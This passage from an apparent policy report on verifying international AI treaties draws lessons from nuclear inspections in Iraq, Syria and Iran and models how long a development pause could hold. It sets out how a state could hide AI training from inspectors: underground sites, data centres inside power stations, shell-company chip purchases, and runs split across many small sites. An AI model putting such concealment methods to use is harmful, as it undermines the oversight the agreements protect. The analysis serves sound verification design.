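Under the safeguards agreements of the 1970s, inspectors checked the material that states declared and had almost no way to look for anything else. Baker lists the reasons experts have given for this gap, mostly without much evidence. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and they doubted that most states could build their own complete fuel cycle. They also thought governments would never let inspectors search freely, and the agency had no good way to search even if they did.

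Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities while under these agreements, and routine inspections did not reveal them. The IAEA concluded that one building in Syria had "very likely" been a reactor, but only several years after Israel bombed it.

Iraq had the most alarming programme. Inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year but saw little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium. It had also been developing a way to enrich uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned decades before. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Prewar estimates had been at least four or five years (Hirsch,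 2004).

Davis and Kay also estimate that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, which suggests that even a large AI project could be kept secret. But the programme left physical traces. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, inspectors noticed a power supply far too large for that purpose. After veterans of the American wartime programme studied photographs of the buildings, inspectors understood the enrichment work much better.

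Even then, the inspectors had trouble getting proof. Iraq kept them out of a military camp for three days, and by the time they got in, the magnets were gone. They photographed the equipment by arriving unannounced at another camp and chasing a convoy of nearly a hundred heavy vehicles. AI chips are much easier to move than those magnets, so a few days' delay could matter at least as much in an AI inspection.

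### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA began to overhaul its safeguards in 1993. Its existing powers allowed some of the new measures, including satellite images and environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and test the dust for nuclear material. Other measures needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model text covering them.

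States choose whether to accept the protocol, but it is binding once in force. A state must then give information about every part of its fuel cycle, from mines to waste, and allow access to it, according to IAEA's *Additional Protocol*. These obligations also cover research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment (IAEA, *Strengthening measures*). Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at 2 or 24 hours' notice.

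Inspectors can also ask to visit other places in the country, within limits that Baker describes. At a location the state has not declared, they must first take environmental samples, and may look around and take other measurements only if the samples don't settle the question. A state that can't provide access must try to satisfy the agency in another way. AI inspectors would have no dust to sample, so a similar agreement would have to let them look inside the building from the start.

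The IAEA counted 144 states with the protocol in force in June 2025. Even with these powers, ruling out secret activity is slow. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both the protocol and a comprehensive agreement in 2024. It was still evaluating possible undeclared activity in another 61.

The IAEA also has no systematic way to search a whole country. Baker finds that it depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to identify suspicious sites. Few other governments will trust a tip alone, since the intelligence agency that supplied it may be biased or lying, but an inspection can confirm it. The United States and China would have plenty of intelligence about each other's data centres, but an AI agreement would still need a way to turn it into evidence both could accept.

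Inspectors' powers also last only as long as the state cooperates. Iran has shut inspectors out of its main enrichment sites and ignored repeated calls to apply its Additional Protocol, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). In June 2026 the IAEA could not tell whether enrichment had stopped, and Iran had declared a new facility at Isfahan.

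### Finding a large AI site

The biggest AI sites are easy to find. The 200,000-chip cluster that xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025 would draw about 280 megawatts if each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. By the end of 2025 several American companies were building sites planned to reach about a gigawatt in 2026, enough for roughly 700,000 H100s.

A violator could manage with much less. The table assumes the same power per chip, a price of about $31,000 per chip, and the realistic speed used earlier.

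| H100s at a secret site | Power | Cost of the chips | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | $31 million | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | $310 million | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | $3.1 billion | 29 days |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how a government could look for such sites without the owner's permission. Commercial satellite images can show details less than a metre across, enough to reveal cooling units and equipment deliveries. Infrared cameras can detect heat, which is hard to mask because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Analysts could also look for unexplained power use, sudden increases in chip imports and large payments to chip makers.

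Each method has a weakness. A violator could build underground and pump the heat into a lake or the sea. It could put the data centre inside a power station, where heavy electricity use would attract no attention. Shell companies could buy the chips, or the country could make its own and leave no customs record. Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods together would catch what any one of them misses. That fails if one disguise defeats several of them, and a data centre inside a power station might escape detection by both heat cameras and power analysts.

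Satellite images would probably reveal a new 140-megawatt site, especially during construction, but identifying what is inside is harder. A large electric steel furnace can use as much power, and a bitcoin mine looks even more like an AI data centre, with rows of hot chips and fans. Tarmiya was also visible but falsely described. Satellite images would therefore be most useful for choosing which buildings to inspect, and an agreement without a right to enter them would leave many suspicions unresolved.

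At 14 megawatts a site is much less conspicuous, because many ordinary factories use that much. Inspectors would then depend more on chip records and informants. Purchases can give a state away even when it has an explanation for them. Syria bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, and said it was for hospital treatment rooms. But Baker cites IAEA findings that the shipping papers gave a different use, and that Syria cancelled the remaining deliveries after Israel bombed the suspected reactor.

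Informants may help less than they would have in Iraq. A training run needs far fewer people than a bomb programme, and the builders and electricians need not know what the chips are for. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewarding informants, as the American financial regulator does by giving them 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Money is a weaker incentive where a government treats informing as treason. Wasil and colleagues also recommend regular interviews with staff, in case an employer stops people from contacting inspectors, but inspectors can only interview people they know about.

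The largest sites take months to build, which gives inspectors time to find them. Even if a violator matched the four-month construction record, inspectors would have about five months before a new site with 100,000 chips finished a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the violator hides the chips in an existing building, inspectors may have only the month that the run takes.

### Spreading a run over many sites

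Developers normally put the chips for a training run close together because the chips exchange a lot of data, but researchers have found ways to reduce the amount. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites combine their changes and start again from the result.

Developers have already split large training runs between data centres. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models, released in 2023, across several. But those were large sites with fast private connections, so the example shows only that a violator could replace one very large data centre with a few slightly smaller ones.

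Public demonstrations over the ordinary internet have been much smaller. In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. The training used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 1,700 times less than 10²⁶. The company reported that the chips spent about 83% of their time computing, or 96% when all were in the United States.

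A loss of 17% would not deter a government. To perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 120 days, it would need about 24,000 H100s at a single site, or 29,000 with that loss. If it divided the 29,000 among 100 sites, each site would have 290 chips and use 0.4 megawatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket, and no one could identify it from satellite images.

But Prime Intellect's figure covers only the time its chips spent waiting for data. Copies of the model that train separately also drift apart, so combining them teaches the model less than the same computation would in one place. This problem tends to grow with the number of copies, so a run over 100 sites could lose much more than 17%. It would also require more leases, technicians and network connections, any of which might expose it.

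Splitting the run across many buildings also does not hide the purchase of 29,000 chips. Inspectors who have tracked every chip since it left the factory will notice that these are missing, however many buildings they end up in. Distributed training mainly makes satellites and power meters less useful for detection, so an accurate register of chips becomes more important.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. If the need falls by a factor r each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take, after t years,

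10²⁶ / rᵗ

The table compares the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite in their draft treaty with a sixfold one.

| Years from now | Threefold fall a year | Sixfold fall a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

Today's run occupies about 96,000 H100s for a month. After three years the same result would take about 3,600 chips at the threefold rate, or 450 at the sixfold rate. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored can perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, which would be enough after five and a half years at the threefold rate, or three and a half at the sixfold rate. Faster chips would make this possible sooner.

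The rate is very uncertain. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, performance that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would take between 6.8 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP three years later, a 25-fold difference.

Epoch AI also measured how well models predict text, which may improve at a different rate from a dangerous skill. Some improvements help large runs more than small ones, so a gain measured on the biggest models may not help someone with 450 chips. On the other hand, the estimate covers only the original training, and a developer who can distil a stronger model needs less compute.

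### Whether to lower the threshold

Baker thinks a threshold should ideally change as algorithms improve, so that it continues to cover high-risk development. If models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP today, a fixed limit will allow equally dangerous models next year. Lowering the limit as training becomes more efficient would keep it at the same level of ability.

A lower threshold would quickly raise the cost of inspections, since a run a tenth of the size takes about ten times as many random chip checks to catch. It would also bring more universities and small companies under the rules, many of them doing nothing dangerous. Shavit notes that old chips without the necessary security features, together with ordinary graphics cards, limit how small a run his scheme can reliably detect. Compliance with a threshold below that limit would be voluntary in practice.

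A lower threshold can also come too late. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. That is below a threshold of 10²⁶, but above the 3.7 × 10²⁴ that the threshold would reach after three years if it were cut threefold each year. The lower threshold would stop others from repeating that run, but anyone can already download the model.

Supporters of a fixed threshold can reply that better algorithms also help large developers. Shavit expects that models with new abilities, to which society most needs time to adapt, will probably still come from training runs big enough to monitor. A fixed threshold would then still cover the newest abilities, while older ones spread through runs too small for it to cover. This may be acceptable in a military contest, but it is much less reassuring if the danger is a biological weapon, since older models would be just as useful for making a pathogen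 as before.

Negotiators could write a schedule of reductions into the agreement, but they would have to guess how fast the limit should fall. If they cut it to a third each year when it needed to fall to a sixth, it would be eight times too high after three years. It would be better to let an agency adjust the limit regularly as evidence came in. States might resist giving an agency that power, since each reduction would ban previously legal work.

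### Breakout time

Governments need to know how long they have to respond to a violation before it succeeds. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at about a year. It limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, because breakout time depends on both the machines and the material already enriched.

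Breakout time for a training run can shrink much faster. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100,000 H100s 145 days. If each year the owner's stock of chips doubles and better algorithms cut the compute required by two-thirds, breakout time falls to 24 days after one year and 4 days after two, even if the owner has obeyed every rule. Monthly inspections would be too slow well before the end of the second year.

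Weights saved from earlier training shorten the time further, much as Iran's 60% enriched uranium does. A developer that has legally trained a model up to the threshold can save it and resume training later. A pause in training therefore leaves each country with its most advanced model and a growing stock of chips, so each would have less and less time to respond if the other resumed training.

### How long a pause could last

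In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan tries to work out when that shrinking time would make a pause collapse. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both agree to stop improving their AI. Gan asks how long the follower would need to catch up in secret.

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's work, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and slows as it closes. In a simplified version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed,

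catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops. With δ = 0.13 and u = 3.9, the follower takes about 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead.

The gap between the two countries stays the same during a pause, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a secret programme begun a year later has twice the research capacity. Catch-up time falls from 12 months for a programme begun at the start of the pause to 8.61 months for one begun after a year and 5.74 months for one begun after two.

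Gan then asks whether both countries would still choose to cooperate. Continued cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, while successful cheating is worth 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If monitoring catches the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. With m the average number of detections per month and w the catch-up time in months, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−m·w). Cheating doesn't pay if

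2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−m·w)) + 3.2 × e^(−m·w)

which requires m·w to be at least 0.383. As w shrinks, m has to rise. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference between cooperating and racing.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring cost needed | Value of cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
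| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the last column falls below 1.0, the value of a race. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. At the original cost, if the leader needs a month to restart its own programme, cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 14.8 instead of 18.9.

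These dates are not forecasts, because Gan assumes the payoffs, says no evidence guides the values behind them, and calls the calibration illustrative. Several inputs, including the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time, are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The monitoring cost is in the model's own units, so Shavit's and Baker's estimates of inspectors and budgets can't be used to check whether 27 is too high or too low.

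Other reasonable assumptions change the result a great deal. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and cooperation fails from the beginning at the original monitoring cost. When Gan uses the calibration's much higher risks of catastrophe instead of the assumed ones, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than restart, so its threat to respond would not be credible.

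Deterrence is also a low standard. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching the follower in time makes cheating unattractive under these payoffs, but a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, m would have to be ln(10)/12, or about 0.19. Monitoring would then cost 5.2, more than three times what either country would pay. This is a serious problem if a single failure could be catastrophic, as Scher and colleagues believe.

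The general pattern is more believable than any of the dates. If chips accumulate during a pause, a secret programme can move faster the later it begins. In Gan's model, catch-up time would not fall during a pause if computing power stopped growing, so a limit on new chips could play the same role in a pause as the limit on centrifuges did in the agreement with Iran. Merely halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises catch-up time at the start from 12 months to 13.3. Verified safety research by both countries also helps because it makes cooperation more valuable, and in one example it delays the date from month 18.9 to month 25.5. But a limit on chips would not stop people from improving algorithms, and a secret programme that started with better algorithms would catch up sooner.
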